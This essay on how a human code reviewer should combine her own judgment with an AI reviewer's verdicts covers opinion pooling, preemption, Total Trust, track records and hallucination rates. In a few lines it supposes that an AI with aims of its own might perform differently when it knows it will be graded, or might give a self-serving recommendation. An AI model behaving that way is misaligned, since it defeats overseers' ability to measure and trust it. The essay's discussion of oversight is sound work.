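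The rule assumes that the AI's stated confidence is accurate, so an overconfident AI will mislead anyone who uses the rule. An AI might state 99.9% confidence in every answer but be right 95% of the time. If the reviewer's own odds of a flaw are 1 to 4, multiplying them by the AI's stated odds of 999 to 1 gives a credence in a flaw of 0.996. Multiplying them by 19 to 1, the odds that match the AI's record, gives 0.83.

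Easwaran and colleagues suggest handling unequal judges by raising each one's odds to a power. An exponent of about 0.43 would turn odds of 999 to 1 into 19 to 1. They acknowledge that an exponent above 1 can have the strange effect of making someone more confident than her adviser. If she has a credence of 0.5 and gives an adviser at 0.8 an exponent of 2, she ends up at 0.94. That makes sense if she knows the adviser is too cautious, but not merely because the adviser is an expert.

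### When agreement should raise confidence

Averaging two credences can never produce one higher than both, but upco often does. In one example from Easwaran and colleagues, two friends are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay and not of Paraguay. After sharing their credences, each should be about 69% sure. In another, borrowed from Christensen, two doctors who are 97% and 96% sure of the same dosage should end up about 99.8% sure.

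This is reasonable if each opinion adds something the other lacks. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) describes someone who is 70% confident, based on recent polls, that a party will win a majority. She meets a rational person who is 80% confident. If his view rests on the same polls plus some others, she should move to 80%, because he has already taken her evidence into account. If he has seen entirely different polls, she should go above 80%, because together they have more evidence than either had alone.

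Upco can work even when the reviewer and the AI have read the same files, as they often have. Easwaran and colleagues return to Christensen's restaurant bill, where both diners see the same total and the total settles what each person owes. Upco still works there because each diner has a separate chance of making an arithmetic mistake. But if the reviewer and the AI tend to misread the same lines of code, multiplying their odds counts part of the same evidence twice.

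Upco also needs a neutral starting point. It treats a credence of 0.5 as no evidence either way, but if one change in ten contains a flaw, a judge who knows nothing else should start at 0.1. Suppose the reviewer and the AI both start there, and each independently finds something suspicious and moves up to 0.3. Multiplying their odds gives a credence of only 0.16, although both have found evidence of a flaw. The low starting point is in both credences, so the multiplication counts it twice. The remedy is to divide the result by the shared starting odds:

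combined odds = reviewer's odds × AI's odds ÷ starting odds

This gives 0.62. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the same correction works when the other party started from a different credence, as long as the reviewer knows that credence. An AI's starting credence may be hard to discover, but if the AI is calibrated, a reviewer can estimate it from the share of changes the AI flags.

On some questions, agreement should raise confidence much less. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who separately toss the same coin, starting with no view about its bias. Suppose each sees 15 heads in 20 tosses and so has a credence of 0.73 that the next toss will land heads. Together they have seen 30 heads in 40, which supports a credence of 0.74. Applying upco directly to their credences about the next toss would give 0.88, while a slightly adjusted average gives the right answer. They should instead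 use upco on their opinions about the coin's bias, and then work out the chance of heads. Similarly, two good reasons to think that a change contains a flaw can make the flaw nearly certain, but two forecasts that an attacker will exploit it this month may both reflect the same unavoidable uncertainty.

No single rule suits every case. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) concludes that the choice depends partly on whether the parties' information is shared or private. Another option is geometric pooling, which for a yes/no question multiplies the two parties' odds and takes the square root, so probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.62. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that when the parties start from the same credences, this method can match Bayesian updating under certain assumptions, whereas linear pooling can do so only in trivial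 cases.

### Does the order of consultation matter?

Another defect of averaging is that when the reviewer consults several sources one at a time, the result depends on the order. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets two peers, one at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. If she averages with the peer at 0.5 first, she ends up at 0.6. If she starts with the peer at 0.8, she ends up at 0.525. Upco gives 0.63 in either order.

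In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) extend the point to sources that address different but related questions. Their example is about elections, but it also works for code. Suppose the reviewer is considering a change and a module that depends on it. She gives a credence of 0.3 to both being flawed, 0.1 to only the change, 0.2 to only the module, and 0.4 to neither. The AI's credence that the change is flawed is 0.8, and a colleague's credence that the module is flawed is 0.6.

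When the AI's opinion shifts her view of the change, she should update her view of the module too. She can keep fixed her probabilities that the module is flawed if the change is flawed and if it isn't, then recalculate using her new credence that the change is flawed. This is called Jeffrey conditionalization. She then does the same in the other direction, using her colleague's opinion of the module to update her view of the change.

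If she uses upco at each step, her final credence is 0.76 in a flawed change and 0.72 in a flawed module, whoever she hears from first. This is because each opinion multiplies her four starting credences by fixed numbers, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. If she uses averaging, her final credence in a flawed module is 0.59 when she consults the AI first and 0.63 when she consults her colleague first.

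Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only upco always avoids this problem. Two credences of 0.5 must combine to 0.5. If one party is at 0.5, raising the other's credence must raise the result. The result can't jump as a credence changes smoothly. Swapping the two credences must not change the result.

The last condition is the doubtful one for an overseer, because it assumes that the parties are equally competent and well informed. Pettigrew and Weisberg leave unequal parties aside, though they suspect that a weighted version of upco would suit some of them. They also accept that the order of consultation should sometimes matter. For example, a pundit might give a serious opinion if consulted first but be too insulted to give one if consulted second. Order could also matter for an AI that sees the reviewer's verdict before forming its own, since its answer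 may then depend on hers.

### Why confidence alone is not enough

Two calibrated judges won't always do better together by following whichever of them is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning calibrated credences into a yes/no verdict does worse than the less accurate judge in some situations, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge.

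A set of 120 changes, made up for illustration, shows how this can happen.

| Number of changes | Reviewer's credence in a flaw | AI's credence in a flaw | How many are flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a credence of 0.9 to 100 changes, of which 90 are flawed, and 0.4 to 20 changes, of which eight are flawed. Either judge alone would make 18 mistakes. Following the more confident judge produces 28, because it flags all 20 changes on which they disagree, and none of those is flawed. Averaging and upco also produce 28. But anyone who had seen the table could make only two mistakes, by clearing every change on which the judges disagree and flagging the rest.

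The example is contrived, but the reviewer who was 99% sure had the same problem. A judge who is calibrated overall may be miscalibrated when the other judge disagrees. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can make combining judgements work. One is independence, which nobody can guarantee between a person and an AI. The other is data on how the two perform together, such as the overlap that Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure.

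The theorem has an exception for certainty, because a calibrated judge who is completely certain is never wrong and can always be followed safely. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions by default, while the other overrules only obvious mistakes. For example, a reviewer who has just used a flaw in a change to read another customer's data can overrule an AI that found the change safe. Being 99% sure isn't enough, because the AI may contradict her in exactly the rare cases where she is wrong.

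## Should a better judge's verdict replace the overseer's own reasons?

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's own verdict as evidence, even though the AI is the better judge. Some philosophers think this is a mistake when one party is clearly superior. Their view, called preemption, is that a person should replace her own reasons with the authority's verdict instead of adding the verdict to them. If a doctor rules out pneumonia, for example, the patient should believe the doctor and give no further weight to her own worries about her cough. Opponents of preemption extend Kelly's total evidence view from peers to authorities, and would still give her worries some weight.

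*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) credits the philosopher Linda Zagzebski with setting much of the agenda for this debate. She adapted the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Zagzebski thinks a person should treat someone else as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting the other's belief is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. Jäger adds that the authority has to be substantially more reliable. Someone who is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time presumably could be one for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

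### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument also comes from Raz. Suppose the reviewer gives the AI's verdict extra weight but doesn't let it replace her reasons, so she adopts its verdict in most disagreements and keeps her own in the rest. Her error rate falls to the AI's in the cases where she adopts its verdict, but stays as high as before in the others. It seems that she can match the AI only by adopting its verdict every time.

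The earlier example with independent mistakes supports this. The reviewer and the AI disagree on 23 of every 100 changes, and the AI is right on 19 of those. If she always follows the AI, she makes five mistakes per 100 changes. If she keeps her own verdict in a random fifth of their disagreements, she can expect to make eight.

However, the argument concerns which side she should take, and leaves open how confident she should be. Suppose the AI is 95% confident in each verdict and she adopts that confidence. She will be right as often as the AI is, but she will be overconfident whenever they disagree, because the AI is right in only 83% of those cases. Her disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong, and preemption requires her to ignore it. Ignoring it does little harm in the example with overlapping mistakes, where the AI is right in 94% of disagreements.

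The argument also assumes that the reviewer can't tell which of her disagreements with the AI she should stand by. Suppose the AI reports a flaw in 100 changes and is right about 90 of them. The reviewer agrees about 60 and thinks the other 40 are safe. If the AI is right about 54 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, the chance of a flaw is 90% whatever she thinks, so her reasons add nothing to the AI's verdict. This could happen if the AI has read everything she has and weighed it properly.

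Now suppose she knows about a setting that blocks outside access to part of the program, and nobody has told the AI about it.

| Changes the AI flags | Number | Actually flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The setting doesn't apply | 90 | 88 |
| The setting blocks outside access | 10 | 2 |

The AI is still right about 90 changes in 100, so she makes ten mistakes if she always follows it. If she overrules it whenever the setting applies, she makes four: two false alarms and two missed flaws. She can therefore improve on the AI's verdicts even if she is a much worse judge of code.

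Defenders of preemption can reply by narrowing the claim. Lackey suggests following an authority unless one is certain it's wrong. The philosopher Bokros, whose model of deference Lange cites, replies that this requires a reliable way of spotting the authority's mistakes. Anyone who can reliably spot them is the better judge of those claims, so the authority isn't an authority on them. Narrowing the claim in this way rescues the argument but makes it less useful, because the reviewer has to work out for each change whether the AI is the better judge, and she can't do that without considering what she knows about the change.

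Even the narrower argument has an exception when the overseer has evidence that the better judge lacks. An amateur detective may find a clue that the police have missed. The chief inspector may still be a better judge than he is of who committed the murder, but he would do better to adopt the view she would hold if she had the clue than the view she holds now. He may not know what that view would be, since a clue that seems to incriminate one suspect may fit the inspector's case against another. The reviewer has an easier task, because she can tell the AI about the setting and ask it to judge the change again.

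### Do an authority's reasons include one's own?

Jäger's first objection to preemption is that authorities don't know everything, can be wrong, and may lack good reasons that a layperson has. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who was once a trainee pilot. Bocheński calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński eventually followed him. The instructor knew the trip by heart, but nothing in the story shows that he had considered Bocheński's reasons for choosing the higher altitude.

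Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemption that depends on what an authority has considered. They argue that an authority's belief usually gives a layperson reason to think that someone has evaluated her evidence better than she has, so the belief is a defeater for her reasoning. Grundmann gives an example of such a defeater in *Preemptive Authority*. If Fred sees widgets that look red, and then learns that a red light is shining on them, their appearance is no longer a reason for him to think they are red, though they may well be.

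This is a good argument when the AI has seen the reviewer's evidence. If the AI has read the same code and usually reads code better than she does, she shouldn't lower her credence in a flaw merely because she finds the code convincing. But the argument gives her no reason to disregard the setting that the AI never saw.

Constantin and Grundmann can accommodate some exceptions. They hold that a question falls outside an authority's domain when a layperson's method for answering it is at least as good as the authority's. For example, an astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible tonight, but anyone with good eyesight can look up and check. Jäger finds this odd because looking up would end the astronomer's authority over the question even if the comet appeared exactly where predicted. For an overseer, though, the dispute is mostly about labels, since both sides agree that she should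 believe what she has seen for herself, such as a flaw that the AI missed and she has just exploited.

The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that even when an authority agrees with a layperson, two reasons support a belief better than one. Jäger reports the argument in terms of probability. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes a claim, and *r* the layperson's own reason for it. If *a* and *r* are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely, the claim is supposed to be more probable given both than given *a* alone.

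But those conditions aren't enough, because Dormandy's conclusion follows only if *r* still makes a difference after one has learned *a*. In the example where the chance of a flaw was 90% whatever the reviewer thought, her opinion added nothing once the AI had given its verdict. Preemptionists often deny that *r* makes a further difference and accuse their opponents of double counting. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.86 in a flaw, partly because the program never checks the length of an input. If the reviewer noticed the same thing and raises her credence to 0.95 by combining the AI's verdict with her own observation, she has counted the missing check twice.

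Jäger replies that the AI's reliance on the missing check is a separate fact from the missing check itself, so it could add support. It gives the reviewer some reassurance that she hasn't misunderstood the code. But it doesn't show that she should be more confident than the AI, which has already taken the missing check into account.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger raises another objection, unrelated to accuracy, and criticises preemption as a "Hobbesian approach" to authority. He points out that good teachers don't want pupils to discard their own reasons and copy the answer, but to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong. A reviewer who only copies verdicts will learn little about code and may become less able to notice when the AI is wrong. That is a reason to keep her thinking about the code, but it isn't evidence about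 whether today's change contains a flaw.

### Outrageous verdicts and bad authorities

Lackey's best-known objection concerns advice that is obviously wrong. If a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should refuse. But if the doctor's verdict has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds left for refusing.

Grundmann answers that an authority's verdict displaces only reasons from the authority's own field. The patient may still notice that other doctors disagree, or that the advice contains a logical mistake. He accepts that this won't let laypeople reject every verdict that strikes them as absurd, and he doesn't think it should, because some of those verdicts are true. For example, if a rope that fits tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round,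 though most people guess that it would still be almost touching it.

The patient can also respond more simply, by reconsidering the doctor's authority. She might have been 99% sure that the doctor was the better judge of any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. When the two beliefs conflict, she should give up the one she was less sure of. The same goes for a reviewer whose AI reports a flaw in a function that doesn't exist, provided her confidence was reasonable to begin with.

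Once people can doubt who is the authority, their own opinions start to matter again. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that the AI is the better judge of a change. If it is, she should adopt its credence of 0.9 in a flaw, and if it isn't, she should keep her own credence of 0.2. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865

Bokros recommends a weighted average of this kind, so Lange counts the model as support for the total evidence view. On this model, preemption is correct only if the overseer is certain that the AI is the better judge. The average is a rough guide at best, since it has the faults of linear pooling and doesn't account for evidence that only she has. But it shows that even an overseer who accepts much of the track-record argument has no reason to ignore her own opinion completely.

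Lackey also worries about people raised in irrational communities. Someone brought up by white supremacists may sincerely judge their leaders to be the best guides to the truth, and preemption then seems to leave her no way to correct what they taught her. Jäger replies that an authority must actually be in a better position to know, so such leaders were never authorities. He admits that this doesn't solve the practical problem, because people often choose the wrong authorities. A reviewer whose colleagues all trust a bad AI system has the same problem. She needs test results from outside the company, because she can't discover her mistake from the AI's own verdicts or her colleagues' opinions of it.

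### Lange's rule for AI

Scholars disagree about whether an AI can be an authority at all. Lange follows the philosopher Rico Hauswald in thinking that some systems may qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", especially if authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) defends the opposite view, that even highly accurate AI systems can't have genuine expertise. Responding to a similar criticism, Majszak and Sartori argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. The reviewer can leave open both this question and whether the AI has beliefs.

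Lange argues that an artificial authority must show sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing reliability checks, and give users a way to notice when they shouldn't rely on it. He thinks few current systems meet this standard, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

He also argues that AI strengthens three of the objections to preemption. Because an AI system is so often right, users may assume that its output already accounts for their reasons, even when it doesn't. AI systems can also influence what people read and believe, while showing fewer signs of error, such as hesitation or self-contradiction, than a human expert would. Finally, a doctor who replaces her reasons with an unexplained output is left with no medical reasons for her diagnosis.

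The first of these worries is about people misjudging an authority, so it is a stronger objection to telling people to preempt than to preemption itself. How well the other two apply depends on the system. They apply well to a program that returns only a diagnosis, but less well to a language model that reviews code, which can point to a line, explain the danger and express doubt. The human reviewer would still have to check whether the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong.

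Lange proposes a total evidence view under which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons instead of replacing them. His rule is that a user should withhold or revisit deference in any of four situations:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI. For example, they tested it on web applications, and the change is to a medical device.
- There are signs that the AI is unreliable, such as a systematic bias or a recurring error.
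- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider, such as the setting it never saw.

Otherwise, the user defers.

That last step makes the rule look a lot like preemption with exceptions. Suppose none of the four conditions applies, and the reviewer has read the same files as the AI. She is 60% sure the code is safe on one change and 99% sure on another. If her confidence is well calibrated and remains so when the AI disagrees with her, then by the earlier calculations the AI's warning has a 93% chance of being correct in the first case and a 16% chance in the second. Under Lange's rule she defers in both cases, so her own reading of the code makes no difference, just as under preemption.

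The exceptions don't clearly distinguish the two views either. Grundmann's version of preemption also limits the authority's domain and allows for disagreement among authorities, and evidence that an AI is unreliable is evidence that it isn't an authority. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower preemption thesis that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. But according to *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*, some of these compromises can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

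On a more charitable reading, Lange uses "defer" to mean giving the AI's verdict heavy weight, since he writes of partial aggregation and of integrating the output with the user's own reasoning. The view then does differ from preemption, but the rule leaves out the most important part, which is how much weight to give. The four conditions are more useful as a checklist of what the reviewer should look into before she relies on the AI's average record. She still has to work out what her credence should be.

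### Total Trust

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows how a reviewer could improve on an AI's credence even if the AI is the better judge. Preemption gets much of its appeal from the assumption that she could only make things worse by departing from a better judge's credence.

A principle called Reflection requires a person who learns an expert's credences to adopt them exactly. This breaks down if the expert doubts her own expertise. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that she is the best judge in the room. On the assumption that she is, I should be certain of it, but Reflection would have me adopt her 80%. Since sensible experts often have such doubts, there must be some other way of deferring to them.

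Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition, Total Trust. Take any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*. A person totally trusts an expert if

her estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, is also at least *t*.

The same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least". For a claim that is either true or false, the estimate is a credence. So if the reviewer learned only that the AI's credence in a flaw was at least 0.9, her own should become at least 0.9. If she learned only that it was at most 0.1, hers should become at most 0.1, but in neither case does she have to match the AI's exact figure.

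The condition covers quantities, such as the number of customer records at risk, because trusting an expert on yes/no claims isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which a person trusts an expert's credence in every claim but would expect to lose a bet that the expert would accept.

They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to two other attitudes. One is preferring to let the expert's credences settle every decision instead of one's own. The other is expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everybody expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other specific number. Expecting the expert to do better on only one popular measure doesn't guarantee Total Trust.

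A forecaster shows how this works. Suppose that over 120 days Alice's forecasts turn out as follows (the numbers are made up).

| Alice's credence in rain | Days | Days with rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 |
| 25% | 70 | 21 |
| 0% | 14 | 0 |

It rained on 48 of the 120 days, so someone who knows only these figures and hasn't heard today's forecast should have a credence of 40% in rain. If she learns that Alice's credence is at least 75%, hers should rise to 75%, because it rained on 27 of those 36 days. If she learns that it is at most 25%, hers should fall to 25%. Alice passes the test at every other threshold too. But someone who learns that Alice's credence is exactly 75% should have a credence of 70%, because it rained on only 21 of those 30 days.

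Now suppose she can take a bet each day that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, which is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. If she relies on her own 40%, she never bets and makes nothing. If she lets Alice's credences decide, she bets on 36 days and makes $108. If she hears each forecast and then uses her own revised credence, she bets only on the six days when Alice is certain and makes $168. Whatever the stakes, she would never expect to do worse by handing the bet to Alice than by relying on her original 40%, but she can do better by listening to Alice and then deciding for herself.

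So a reviewer can rank the AI above herself and still improve on its verdict. In the forecasting case, the improvement comes from knowing Alice's record and requires no opinion about the clouds. A preemptionist might accept that kind of correction. But the reviewer can also improve on the AI's credence with evidence about the change itself, such as the blocked access.

Many AI systems that are more accurate than their overseers would still fail the test. The earlier AI, for example, was 99.9% confident in every verdict but right only 95% of the time. Given that its credence in a claim is at least 0.999, the reviewer's credence should be only 0.95, which is below the threshold. If releasing a safe change saves one day's work and releasing a flawed one loses a hundred, a reviewer who adopted the AI's credences would release every change it clears. At the true rate of 95%, each release would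 lose about four days on average, so she would do better to hold them all back.

Most deference is also limited to certain topics, as when the reviewer trusts the AI about memory handling but not about cryptography. Dorst and colleagues prove that the link between Total Trust and expected accuracy holds for a single quantity. They conjecture, but haven't fully proved, that the link between Total Trust and decisions also holds when the trust covers only some questions.

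Their account of decisions also assumes that the expert supplies the credences while the person deferring supplies the goals. If the AI has a credence of 0.2 in a flaw and recommends releasing the change, it may be giving more weight to speed than the company would. The theorem gives the reviewer no reason to follow that recommendation. She could accept the 0.2 and still hold the change back, as with the payments program. The account further assumes that the credences are sincere, which rules out what Lackey calls a predatory expert, who abuses others' trust. When the reviewer asks the AI for advice, she should therefore ask how likely a flaw is and how much damage it could do, and then weigh the risk against the delay herself.

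## What can a partial track record show?

So far we have treated the reviewer's 80% and the AI's 95% as exact. A real reviewer is more likely to know that outside testers checked 20 changes that she and the AI had both judged, and that the AI was right about 19 of them. That is still 95%, but a worse system could have got 19 out of 20 by luck. The 20 changes may also differ from today's change in ways that matter.

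### Estimating from twenty cases

To allow for luck, the reviewer can start from a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any checking. She then weights each accuracy by how well it predicts the record. A system with accuracy x gets 19 out of 20 right with a probability proportional to x¹⁹(1 − x), so accuracies near 0.95 get the most weight and those below 0.70 get almost none. The average comes out as if she had seen two extra cases, one right and one wrong:

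expected accuracy = (19 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 0.91

The chance that the AI's true accuracy is below 0.80 is the share of the weight that lies below 0.80:

21 × 0.80²⁰ − 20 × 0.80²¹ = 0.06

Twenty cases are therefore enough to make her fairly sure that the AI is right more than 80% of the time. They tell her much less about disagreements. Suppose she and the AI differed on only four of the twenty changes, and the AI was right about three of those. The same method gives an expected win rate of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67, and the chance that the true rate is under one half is

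5 × 0.5⁴ − 4 × 0.5⁵ = 0.19

So there is nearly one chance in five that she is the one who is usually right when they differ.

The overseer should use 0.67 for the next contradiction. She shouldn't lower it further because the record is short, since the calculation already accounts for that. But when the record is short, each new result should change her estimate more. If the AI loses the next disagreement, its expected win rate drops to 0.57, whereas after 300 wins in 400, one more loss would barely change it.

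She could also use the odds rule for independent mistakes. The AI's only error was in the disagreement it lost, so she was right about 17 of the twenty cases. Adding the two extra cases to each record gives odds of 20 to 2 for the AI and 18 to 4 for her. Dividing the AI's odds by hers gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, that the AI is right when they differ. This method uses all twenty cases but assumes that their mistakes are independent. Counting disagreements directly doesn't need that assumption, but it uses only four cases.

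Collecting more disagreements takes many checks. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 23 changes in a hundred, so testers who pick changes at random must check about 435 to find a hundred disagreements. When only one change in ten contained a flaw, the AI reported a flaw where the reviewer saw none on 55 changes in a thousand, and finding twenty of those disagreements would take about 360 checks. If the AI was right in 15 of the twenty, the chance that it is right in less than half of all such disagreements would fall to about 1%, but the true share could still easily be anywhere from 56% to 87%.

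With so few cases, the starting assumption matters a great deal. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the standard way to express it, as a number of imagined past successes and failures. The larger the total, the more slowly new evidence changes the estimate. Suppose published tests lead the reviewer to expect the AI to win 83% of disagreements, and she weights that expectation as ten cases. Three wins in four then bring her estimate to (8.3 + 3) / (10 + 4), or 0.81, instead of 0.67.

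### Which past cases count?

Every estimate of this kind depends on a reference class, meaning the set of past cases the overseer treats as similar to the present one. The overseer could group today's code change with all code changes, with changes to cryptographic code, or only with this programmer's changes to cryptographic code. The cases in a narrower class resemble the present one more closely, but there are fewer of them.

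The overseer can combine the AI's record on the topic in dispute with its record on other topics. Suppose the AI has won one of four disagreements about cryptography and 30 of 40 about everything else. From a uniform prior, the cryptography cases alone give a probability of 0.33 that the AI is right in the next cryptography disagreement. If she instead starts from the 75% it won elsewhere, gives that the weight of eight cases, and adds the four from cryptography, she gets (6 + 1) / (8 + 4), or 0.58. The weight of eight is a judgement about how much the AI's ability varies between topics. If it varies a lot, she should use a smaller number.

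Published scores can help with that judgement. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports separate results for fields such as law, health and software engineering, and for each programming language within software engineering.

People carry expectations from one kind of task to another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants work with a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, with a fixed accuracy on each task. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Success at one task is some evidence about another if good systems tend to be good at both, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting rational users to start afresh with each task. The carry-over is a mistake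 only if it is larger than the connection between the tasks justifies. That connection can be weak, and an overseer who has watched an AI write excellent code knows little about whether it can read a wiring diagram.

A new version of a model also changes the reference class, and it can be worse at a particular job even if it is better overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, gained 2 points on the firm's general index over its predecessor but lost 14 on a test of answering questions about code, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A reviewer's months of records on the old version would have been a poor guide to the new one. She should still use them but give them the weight of fewer cases, as with disagreements about other topics.

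### Which answers get graded, and by whom?

The testers may have chosen the twenty changes because they were easy to check. Suppose an automatic test can settle whether there is a flaw in 400 of 500 changes, and a specialist would need a week to check each of the other 100. The AI is right on 98% of the easy changes and 83% of the hard ones, or 95% overall. The reviewer is right on 85% and 60%, or 80% overall. If their mistakes are independent within each group, the AI is right in 90% of their disagreements on easy changes but only 76% on hard ones. A company that grades only the easy changes will find the 90% figure and may apply it to the hard ones too.

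Selective grading can also make the AI look worse than it is. In the earlier example with 100 flaws in 1,000 changes, the AI correctly reported 95 flaws and raised 45 false alarms. If the testers examine only the changes it flags, they will find it right 68% of the time, although it judged 95% of all changes correctly. They will never discover the five flaws it missed. All of this assumes the AI works the same way whether or not anyone will grade it, which may be false of a system with aims of its own.

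A track record can also mislead when experts supply the "correct" answers, because if the AI contradicts those experts and is right, the record counts it as wrong. The literature on medical AI that Lange cites includes a 2021 critique by Lebovitz and colleagues of training and evaluating AI on expert knowledge. The distortion can be severe when the overseer learned the job from the same experts and shares their mistakes. In the following invented example, senior staff supply the "correct" answers for 200 changes and are right about 180. The reviewer makes the same 20 mistakes and 20 more of her own, and the AI's mistakes are independent of everyone else's.

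| Changes | Number | AI actually right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior staff and reviewer both right | 160 | 152 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 20 | 19 |
| Senior staff and reviewer both wrong | 20 | 19 |

The AI is right on 95% of the changes and the reviewer on 80%, as before. But the AI agrees with the senior staff on 172 of the 200 changes (86%) and the reviewer agrees with them on 180 (90%), so she has the better official record. The AI and the reviewer disagree on 46 changes. The AI is right about 38 of these but is recorded as right about only 19. A reviewer who trusted the record would conclude that she is usually right when they disagree, although the AI is right more than four times out of five. The error would favor the AI instead if it had learned from the senior staff's verdicts and the reviewer hadn't.

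The best remedy is an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a successful break-in or the result of a biopsy. Mathematics offers the cleanest examples. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 conjectures and had a computer check its proofs line by line. They still had to make sure that each formal statement meant the same as the original conjecture, and they dropped 13 of the 100 after an audit.

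### Failures on easy questions

An overseer would need less data if she could tell in advance where an AI will fail, but AI failures are harder to predict than human ones. With people, difficulty is a fair guide, and someone who can prove a theorem can usually count the cups on a table. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question.

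The 96% to 98% range is the relevant figure for a single contradiction. Much of the drop to 86% is arithmetic, since even four independent attempts that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 89% of the time. The lower figure matters to an overseer who wants to leave the AI alone with a long series of such tasks. But a 97% success rate doesn't settle a contradiction when the question is easy for the overseer. If she is right 99% of the time about what she can plainly see, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's, she is right in about three-quarters of their disagreements.

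In the same results, the top five models got the answer right at least once in four tries in every group of related questions, so their failures on these questions were lapses and not a complete lack of ability. This suggests a simple check, in which the reviewer asks the AI again in a fresh session or with different wording. If the answer changes, the first one deserves less weight. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence for the AI than a changed answer is against it, because on a hard question a model can make the same mistake every time.

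Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This gives an overseer some reason to trust her own eyes when the AI contradicts her about a screenshot. How much reason depends on how many of the questions involved images, because if most of them did, most of the errors could involve images even if the models were no worse at those questions.

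The test doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong and reviewers thought a failure would look absurd. But they found hundreds of these questions, starting from examples that had surprised people on social media, which shows that human intuition about what is easy is a poor way to predict where a model will go wrong.

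### Answers and guesses

A system that doesn't know something can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis measures this with a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the firm put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

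A rate of 59% leaves out all the questions the model got right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. An overseer wants to know how often an answer is correct when the model gives one. Leaving partial answers aside, the overseer can calculate this for three of the models from the published figures, because the firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

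| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct when it commits to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% |

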